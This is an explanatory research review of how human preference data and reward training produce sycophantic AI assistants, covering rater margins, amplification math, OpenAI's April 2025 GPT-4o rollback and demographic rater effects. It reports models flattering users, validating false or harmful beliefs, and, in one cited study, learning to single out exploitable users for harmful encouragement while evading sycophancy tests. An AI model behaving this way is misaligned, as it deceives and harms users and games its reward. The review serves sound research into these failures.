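The last column, calculated from the others, shows that when two answers differ in agreeability, the more agreeable one wins equally often in HH-RLHF and Arena, 59% of the time. HH-RLHF has a wider margin than Arena only because its answers differ in agreeability more often. If the answers differed in nothing else, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert 59% into a score difference of about 0.36, and Community Alignment's 52% into about 0.10.

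Much of this agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 on Arena. The grader also flagged each answer that agreed when it should have objected. On Arena, only the chosen answer was flagged in 10.9% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Raters also penalized answers that wrongly contradicted the user. In 6.3% of Arena pairs, only the rejected answer did this, and in 2.2%, only the chosen answer did. This gap of about 4 points is twice as large as the gap for unwarranted agreement. Part of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected when they are right. A developer who removed every preference for agreement from the data would also remove the penalty for wrongly contradicting users.

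The average conceals some much larger margins, however. The table shows a selection.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

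The moral and interpersonal category covers cases like that of a tenant in the study's grading examples, who plans to use several accounts to wreck her landlord's online ratings. He ignored black mould until her daughter fell ill, and she thinks he deserves it. A sycophantic answer tells her that other tenants should know. A better one sympathises but points out that posting fake reviews is different from posting an honest one. When users made invalid claims of this general type on Arena, the more agreeable answer won far more often than it lost.

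The margin also varied with how users phrased their claims. The grader rated each user's openness to disagreement from the wording of the conversation. For contested claims on Arena, the margin was 18.8 points when the user treated the matter as settled and 6.0 when the signals were mixed. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so these users slightly preferred to hear that they were wrong. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so it is not surprising that someone who asks for reassurance then votes for it. The effect of stakes is harder to explain. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

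### Why Arena and Community Alignment differ

Comparing Arena's +23.4 with the other dataset's −2.3 can't isolate the effect of the rater pool on how flattery is rated, because the two datasets differ in almost every other respect as well. Arena's raters are self-selected visitors, while the other pool is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests that representative pools may better capture people's objections to unwarranted agreement, but this comparison is too confounded to establish that.

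The candidate answers may matter most. An Arena pair usually comes from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be better written or more complete, and voters may have chosen it for that reason. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers to a prompt, under an instruction to express diverse values. Quality should vary less there, which would shrink any margin for agreeable answers that came from their quality. The answers also seldom differed in agreeability, with 70% of comparisons tied.

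PRISM and Community Alignment measured different preferences because their raters chose between different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they brought up the environment. Movva and colleagues note that raters for both datasets were given the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. Community Alignment's raters therefore began conversations themselves, much as Arena's voters do, so writing one's own prompts can't by itself explain the contrast between Community Alignment and Arena.

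The conversations also differ. Among the examples Meta's researchers graded, 37% of those from Community Alignment touched on how users see themselves, compared with about 10% of those from Arena. Arena also had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. The raters' tasks differ too, since Arena voters pick a favourite in a contest between models, while Community Alignment raters know the exercise is about values and may judge more sternly.

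Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. The study reports any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, half of them ties, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Arena's +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but −2.3 might be indistinguishable from it. Community Alignment's raters also didn't always resist agreement. Among those in the United States, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, based on 375 pairs and with a margin of error of at least 7 points.

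These margins also depend on the AI grader. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average margin stayed positive in all three datasets, and Community Alignment's was always the smallest, between 1.5 and 3.4 points. On individual pairs of answers, however, any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time about which answer was more agreeable, or whether both were equally so. If the grading errors behind these disagreements are random, they make the margins look smaller than they are. If the graders share a bias, such as mistaking politeness for agreement, comparing them won't reveal it. In a narrower check against human judgment, the default grader matched the majority of three of the study's authors on 92% of 299 answers. In every disagreement, the grader had flagged unwarranted agreement and the majority had not.

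Meta also has a stake in the comparison, because it built Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. Three of the study's authors, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, helped to create it. The datasets and the study's code are public, so others can check the numbers. Milli also co-wrote *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which reports a less flattering result for Community Alignment. Its raters favoured answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, by 12 points. This result is ambiguous, because some of the critical answers were off the point, such as a lecture on sustainability for someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event. To find out whether the difference between the datasets comes from who the raters are, researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions.

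## How a slight preference for agreement grows in training

When two answers in HH-RLHF or on Arena differ in how much they agree with the user, raters choose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Training on even this mild preference can make an assistant agree much more often than before. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens, counting only agreement with false beliefs.

### A 55 to 45 preference

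In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise and says they think it can, which is wrong. Suppose the base policy agrees with this user 30% of the time and corrects them the other 70%. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same score, and so do all correcting answers. As in the cover-letter example, a 55% preference means the agreeing answers score about 0.20 higher.

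Training reweights each answer by e^(β × score). In Shapira and colleagues' notation, a larger β means stronger pressure. The odds of agreement become

odds after training = (0.30 / 0.70) × e^(0.20 × β).

Each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45. Agreement rises from 30% to about 34% at β = 1, 54% at β = 5, 76% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20. These differences come entirely from the pressure the developer chooses, since the raters' choices stay the same. The same arithmetic makes any answer that most raters like slightly less increasingly rare, including answers that a minority prefers.

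The effect also depends on how often the base policy already agrees with the user. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same preference would raise that to only 2.7% at β = 5. When a model is confident of the facts, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

### When agreement rises

Real answers of the same kind don't all get the same score, so the general result uses averages. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

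agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the answers the base policy already gives, r is an answer's score, and Z is the average of the weights e^(βr). The covariance is positive when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

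where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.222 − 1) / 1.067, or 4.4 percentage points.

Under weak pressure the formula becomes simpler still, because e^(βr) is then close to 1 + βr. The change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × Δ, where Δ is the mean reward gap:

Δ = average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers.

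If Δ is positive, a little training makes the model more sycophantic. If it is negative, a little training makes the model less so.

Strong pressure can reverse this growth in agreement, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 correcting answers score 0 and the other, an unusually clear and tactful correction, scores 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.95 higher on average. If agreement starts at 30%, it rises to 39% at β = 0.5, but only to 32% at β = 1, and it falls to about 1% at β = 2 because the model now gives the tactful correction almost every time. A rare flattering answer with a very high score would instead increase agreement.

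Developers can also select for high scores without training the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Average agreement then changes by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where A is an answer's agreement and U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. A larger N acts like a larger β.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

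A reward model can learn to score agreement above correction only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs in a bias statistic:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap. In the muscle example, both are 0.20.

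B is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time on nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, so weak training would make the model less sycophantic. We therefore can't tell from the 59% figure for HH-RLHF and Arena how training on them affects agreement with false beliefs.

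Real choices never fit the formula perfectly. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee:

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)).

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting win rates on mixed pairs, and all the win rates, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 10%, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22, which is more than the preference in the muscle example. The reward model may still learn a slight preference for agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

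The bias favors whatever stance the user takes. Raters could reward agreement with a user who supports a policy and also with one who opposes it, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides would still train the reward model to score agreement higher.

### Changing the rater pool

Now suppose the pool has two groups. Members of the first choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time, and members of the second choose it 45% of the time. If the first group makes up a share q of the pool, the pool chooses agreement with probability 0.45 + 0.20q, which exceeds 50% when q is more than a quarter. The table shows what happens to a base policy that agrees 30% of the time.

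| First group's share of the pool | Pool chooses agreement | Agreement at β = 5 | Agreement at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 14% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 26% | 16% |
| 25% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 51% | 34% | 49% |
| 50% | 55% | 54% | 96% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the pool's preference rises by only two percentage points, which would be hard to notice in the preference data. Under strong pressure, though, the assistant's agreement with false beliefs rises from 16% to 49%. A change of vendor could unintentionally shift the pool's preference by two points.

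The tipping point depends on how strongly the second group objects to agreement. If its members were indifferent and chose each answer half the time, even a few raters from the first group would make agreement rise.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive reward gap is, using questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

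Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how often agreement scores higher, how large the score gaps are, and how often the base policy agrees.

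The researchers next separated the prompts with a positive gap from those with a negative one and applied best-of-N selection to a second model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This result is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But the gap was calculated from answers that a model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted how sycophancy would change in answers that the second model wrote without those instructions. On the full set of prompts, the second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

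Besides agreeing more, a model told to support the user probably also sounds more encouraging and hedges less, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the 30% to 40% could therefore reflect a preference for style rather than agreement. A few prompts also involve no false belief, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial reward models are often much larger than the three tested, and their gaps could be different.

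Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from adding sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, where λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the muscle example λ is 0.20, which cancels the raters' preference and returns agreement to 30%. Agreement goes no lower because the correction doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base policy. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, but endorsement is often implicit, and the assistant could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection with a similar penalty.

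### Do people reward their own beliefs?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose a false answer over a true one. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even while knowing that it is wrong, or may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest in author-coupled rating, where people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who writes that muscle turns into fat presumably believes it, but only some independent raters will. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent rating does.

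In the two-group pool, suppose the first group is the people who share the user's false belief. If one independent rater in ten shares it, the pool chooses agreement 47% of the time, and training at β = 5 lowers the assistant's agreement from 30% to 19%. If users rate the answers to their own prompts, all the raters are in the first group, and the same training raises the assistant's agreement to 90%. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that having users rate their own answers does the most harm when the misconception is unusual, because independent raters are almost as biased as the user when nearly everyone shares it.

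Among the public datasets, people rated answers to their own prompts in HH-RLHF, Arena and PRISM, but not in MultiPref. People who wrote their own prompts didn't necessarily believe what they typed. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote prompts as paid work, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes them as playing the role of a user. Some of them were trying to provoke harmful answers. Arena's visitors may type a false claim to see whether a model catches it. PRISM's participants probably meant what they wrote more often, but many of their conversations were about values, where there may be no false belief to correct.

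Some of Community Alignment's prompts came from participants and others were written in advance, according to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country preference dataset. This partial author coupling could be one of many reasons the margin in favour of agreeable answers is smaller there than in HH-RLHF or on Arena.

Researchers could still use the mixture for an easy first test by comparing the margin on participants' own prompts with the margin on the prepared ones, because Zhang and colleagues recruited the raters and generated the answers for both. There is plenty of data for this, since *PLURAL* still had 53,988 rows for India alone when it kept only participants' own prompts. But the instructions asked participants to write about "something important to you", so their prompts may concern more personal matters than the prepared ones, and a difference between the two sets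 could come from the topics.

A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers would collect prompts from people who really hold a false belief, ask strangers what they believe, then show the same two answers to each prompt's author and to the strangers, with the same instructions. If self-agreement is the cause, strangers who share the belief should favour the agreeing answer as much as the authors do. If the authors favour it more, people must also dislike being corrected themselves. If strangers who know the truth favour it too, they are probably choosing what seems kind. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 55% preference and a 50% one, the usual standard, would require about 1,600 independent comparisons in each group. The conjecture also covers the trained models, so the researchers would then need to train a reward model and an assistant on each group's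 choices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who rate answers inside a chat product are always rating replies to their own messages. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. The company withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in two posts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

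The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29. It described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second post, on May 2, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

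This fits the arithmetic of the mean reward gap. Suppose correction scores 0.3 higher than agreement on the main signal, while agreement scores 0.5 higher on a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, agreement's combined advantage is 0.8w − 0.3, which is positive once w exceeds 37.5%. Raising w can therefore reverse the assistant's behaviour even if neither signal changes. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its weights or scores.

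OpenAI's checks before launch also relied on users' approval. Its A/B tests gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the new version, but the tests measured thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

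The posts are good evidence of what OpenAI did but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report results for the same update without the thumbs signal, which would isolate the signal's effect.

### What happens when reactions become the reward

In a cleaner experiment published by Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They tested each version on at least a million live prompts. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, while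 helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. The experiment shows that users' reactions can change an assistant's manner, but it doesn't show whether they also made the assistant more sycophantic, because Han and colleagues did not measure agreement with false claims. The reactions came from very few people, since only about one message in a thousand received a heart.

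*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from another Meta team, describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team linked this habit to ChatGPT's sycophancy. After one version failed, the team stopped training directly on predicted user reactions and used them only as one of several scores for selecting training examples.

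These teams looked mainly at averages over all users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward bad answers. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it. When only 2% did, the model learned to pick out those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice.

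The general result allows for this because the reward gap can differ between prompts. The prompts contained clues about the user, so the gap could be positive for the 2% and negative for the rest. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change. Adding safety examples from HH-RLHF did little to prevent it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about them. Raters who chat with the model themselves, as HH-RLHF's did, are an exception. Author coupling may therefore carry a second risk, since it gives the model information about the person who will judge it.

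Later work found that a model's behaviour depends on whether it can tell what users want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba to comfort simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. For half the posts, the forum's readers had decided that the poster was at fault.

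The untrained model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The rate rose almost as much for people who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who didn't (13 points). The model had become more willing to side with everyone, including people who were in the right, but no worse at telling who was at fault.

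Validation-seekers raised the rate even when they made up only 12% of the pool, and there was no tipping point at a quarter. This is probably because the model rarely challenged users during training, so the other users had few chances to reward it for doing so. In practice they were close to indifferent, and a minority with a clear preference could determine which way training moved the model.

When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like Williams and colleagues' model. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided less often than before training with other users who were at fault. Both studies used small models and simulated users, so the size of these effects in commercial assistants is unknown. But those assistants increasingly have access to profiles and past conversations, which can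 reveal what a user would like to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 fully trained models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points.

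## Do different groups of raters produce different models?

When an assistant is strongly optimised for its raters' preferences, a small shift in those preferences can greatly change how often it agrees with false beliefs. A developer might accidentally cause such a shift by changing the mix of men and women, or of liberals and conservatives, among the raters. This would change the assistant's behaviour only if the groups rate answers differently and the difference persists through training.

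A difference in the scores two groups give may not carry over to the models trained on their ratings. Reward models and DPO learn from which of two answers was rated higher. If one group scores every answer a point higher than another group does but ranks the answers in the same order, both groups' ratings have the same effect on training. Two groups with identical average scores could also produce very different models if they prefer different answers. A survey showing that men and women give different scores is therefore little help in predicting how the resulting models would differ.

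### How the groups rated

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied both the ratings and the models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific between September 2024 and January 2025. Each participant read five answers and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, or 27,375 in total. About three people rated each answer.

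All the prompts concerned gender, so that differences between topics would not be mistaken for differences between raters. Many came from collections meant to provoke harmful or biased output. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality. Some of the answers were vile, and raters of a commercial assistant would probably see a narrower range of answers.

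The researchers then estimated how each rater characteristic related to the ratings, holding the others fixed. They report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but this is a difference in odds and sounds larger than it is. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a share of raters, assuming half of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality being rated.

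| Group | Comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
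| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The analysis estimated 70 differences, and only these seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold. All but the conservatives' higher marks for emotional awareness also pass a 1% threshold, at which chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so most of the seven are probably real. The age result is odd because participants over 60 rated helpfulness much as the youngest did, although there were only 46 of them. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

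### What the trained models did

To find out whether these differences persisted after training, Ali and colleagues compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side. They used DPO to train a separate copy of each of seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of each answer between 0 and 1 and marked emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

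Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', and White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'. In both emotional-awareness comparisons, about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. These differences appeared only in the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not noticeably change the models' emotional awareness.

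Relative to the overall effect of training, the gap between groups is larger for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the gap between men and women is about a seventh of that reduction. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between liberals and conservatives is more than half of that increase.

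The p-values, between 0.001 and 0.010, make the evidence look stronger than it is. They account for variation between the seven models but not between raters, because all seven models learned from the same raters. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a different 138 might have produced a different model. A useful control would be to split the women randomly into two halves and train a model on each. If those two models also differed by 0.035, the result could be explained without gender.

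### Strict raters and generous ones

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Ali and colleagues explain this only in general terms, saying that groups differ in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality.

The results are less puzzling if we think of high marks as lenient rating, because in all three comparisons the stricter group's ratings produced the better-scoring model. Women were stricter than men about toxicity, and their ratings produced the less toxic models. Liberals and White participants were stricter about emotional awareness, and their ratings produced the more emotionally aware models.

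A plausible explanation is that generous raters more often give two answers the same top score. Suppose one answer responds carefully to a user's distress and another offers a stock phrase of sympathy. A strict rater might give them a 4 and a 2, and a generous rater a 5 and a 4. Both would train the model toward the careful answer. But if the generous rater gives both a 5, the scores don't show the model which one to prefer. A generous group's ratings may therefore contain less information about what separates a good answer from a mediocre one. Ali and colleagues did not test this, and three comparisons are too few to establish a rule.

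Careless or inconsistent rating could have a similar effect, but it doesn't fit the comparison by ethnicity very well. Black participants agreed with one another about toxicity more than White participants did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 against 0.35). The figures for emotional awareness could be different.

### The judge's own leanings

The other possible explanation is the way GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness. If its scores match what liberal and White raters consider emotionally aware, models trained on those raters' feedback will score higher. Conservative and Black raters might judge the same answers the opposite way.

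Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. They therefore disagreed with it on about 15 answers per hundred, while the difference between the groups' models is only about five per hundred. Errors could create this difference if they fell mostly on one model's answers, whereas errors that fell equally on both would only make the comparison less precise.

AI judges tend to agree with some groups of people more than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared their ratings with those of different groups of people. When the models weren't told whose view to take, they matched White and college-educated raters best. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between their match with White raters and with Black raters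 was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of a judge's ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

The 23 models did not include GPT-4o-mini, and none of the tasks tested emotional awareness, so this shows only that the worry is reasonable. The worry also applies unequally to the three comparisons. The judges matched men and women almost equally well, with average gaps below 0.01, so the toxicity result for gender is easier to trust than the emotional-awareness result for ethnicity. The data did not cover politics.

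Telling the judge to answer as a Black rater could make its ratings match Black raters' judgments less closely. This happened when Occhipinti and colleagues tried it with the instruction-following models, and the match worsened most for offensiveness. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080, so the models moved toward a stereotype that exaggerated the real difference.

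A better test would have members of both groups rate answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which. If each group found its own model more emotionally aware, the models would have learned two different ideas of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's score would only show which idea its judgments matched. If both groups rated the liberal-trained or White-trained model higher, the generosity explanation would look stronger.

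### The scale raters use

The number of points on the rating scale mattered about as much as the sex of the rater. Ali and colleagues trained models on three versions of the toxicity ratings. The five-point version lowered toxicity by 0.242, the three-point version (disagree, neutral, agree) by 0.225, and the two-point version by 0.198. The 0.044 difference between the five-point and two-point versions is slightly larger than the 0.035 difference between women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than either.

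A coarser scale loses information much as a generous rater does. A yes-or-no scale records "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer. This matters for developers who reduce graded preferences to a win or a loss, as Anthropic did with its early eight-grade interface, although Anthropic's raters were comparing two answers and the raters here marked each answer separately.

All the raters used a five-point scale, and the researchers merged categories afterwards to create the coarser scales. For the two-point version, they also dropped every neutral rating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coarser ratings from the effect of less data. Raters might also have answered differently if they could choose only between yes and no. Ali and colleagues recommend collecting ratings directly on each scale.

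### Which finished models people prefer

Preferences among existing models varied by region in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM data, although the researchers did not train models on different groups' ratings. They ranked 21 models using the conversations of 1,246 participants, who had each held the same number of conversations of each type. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher in Africa.

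A small difference in taste, or none at all, could move a model several places in these rankings. The top ten models were close together, and rankings based on a random sample of 100 people were also unstable.

The subject of the conversation also affected how participants rated the models. An open model called Zephyr did well when participants raised something controversial and less well when they could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Different groups also raised different subjects. Women and non-binary participants talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region. About 11% of the links tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a threshold that chance alone would meet 1% of the time.

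When raters write their own prompts, recruiting a different group changes the questions as well as the opinions of the answers. Ali and colleagues avoided this by having every participant rate answers from the same set. PRISM is closer to how people use an assistant, but its regional differences could come partly from what people in each region discussed.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated the choice a developer faces. They repeatedly drew a sample of American participants, found the model it rated highest, and calculated how satisfied everyone else would be with that model. Small samples were more likely to pick a poor model. Samples of 100 men tended to pick models that satisfied other people less than the models picked by 100 representative participants. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 White participants picked models that were slightly better for the population as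 a whole but worse for non-White participants, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White samples.

No sample of raters could have picked a model that pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American data was people's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people who saw it preferred another model.

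### Region and vocabulary

A popular explanation for why assistants overuse words such as "delve" is that many raters live in countries where these words are more common in formal English, and that these raters reward answers that sound right to them.

Raters' regional English could explain a model's frequent use of words like "delve" only if those words were more common in that English, the raters preferred answers containing them, and training amplified that preference. Showing that the raters like "delve" would not be enough, because raters elsewhere might like it just as much. A direct test would ask people in different regions to choose between answers that differ in a single word. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues ran this test. The words could also come from the text a model first learns from, or from sample answers like those contractors wrote for InstructGPT. The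 regional explanation is a conjecture, and would remain one even if raters' choices turned out to explain the vocabulary.

### Groups and the people in them

People in the same group often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' data, alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.33 for toxicity among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, and 0.38 among women and among men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned from women who often disagreed with one another.

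In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well people's demographics predict their ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a code identifying the rater, or both.

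When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographics improved the predictions a little and the code improved them much more. Using both was barely better than using the code alone. When the test used raters who were absent from training, demographics barely helped.

The researchers found that nearly all the apparent gain from using demographics came from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his personal habits from it. There was no consistent gain for profiles that many raters shared.

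This doesn't contradict Ali and colleagues. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of women and men, and 50% of the women and 45% of the men call an answer toxic. Guessing "not toxic" for every rater would be right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's gender wouldn't improve on that, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men and either guess is right half the time for women. But replacing the men with women would raise the share of "toxic" ratings from 47.5% to 50%, and training responds to such averages over thousands of ratings.

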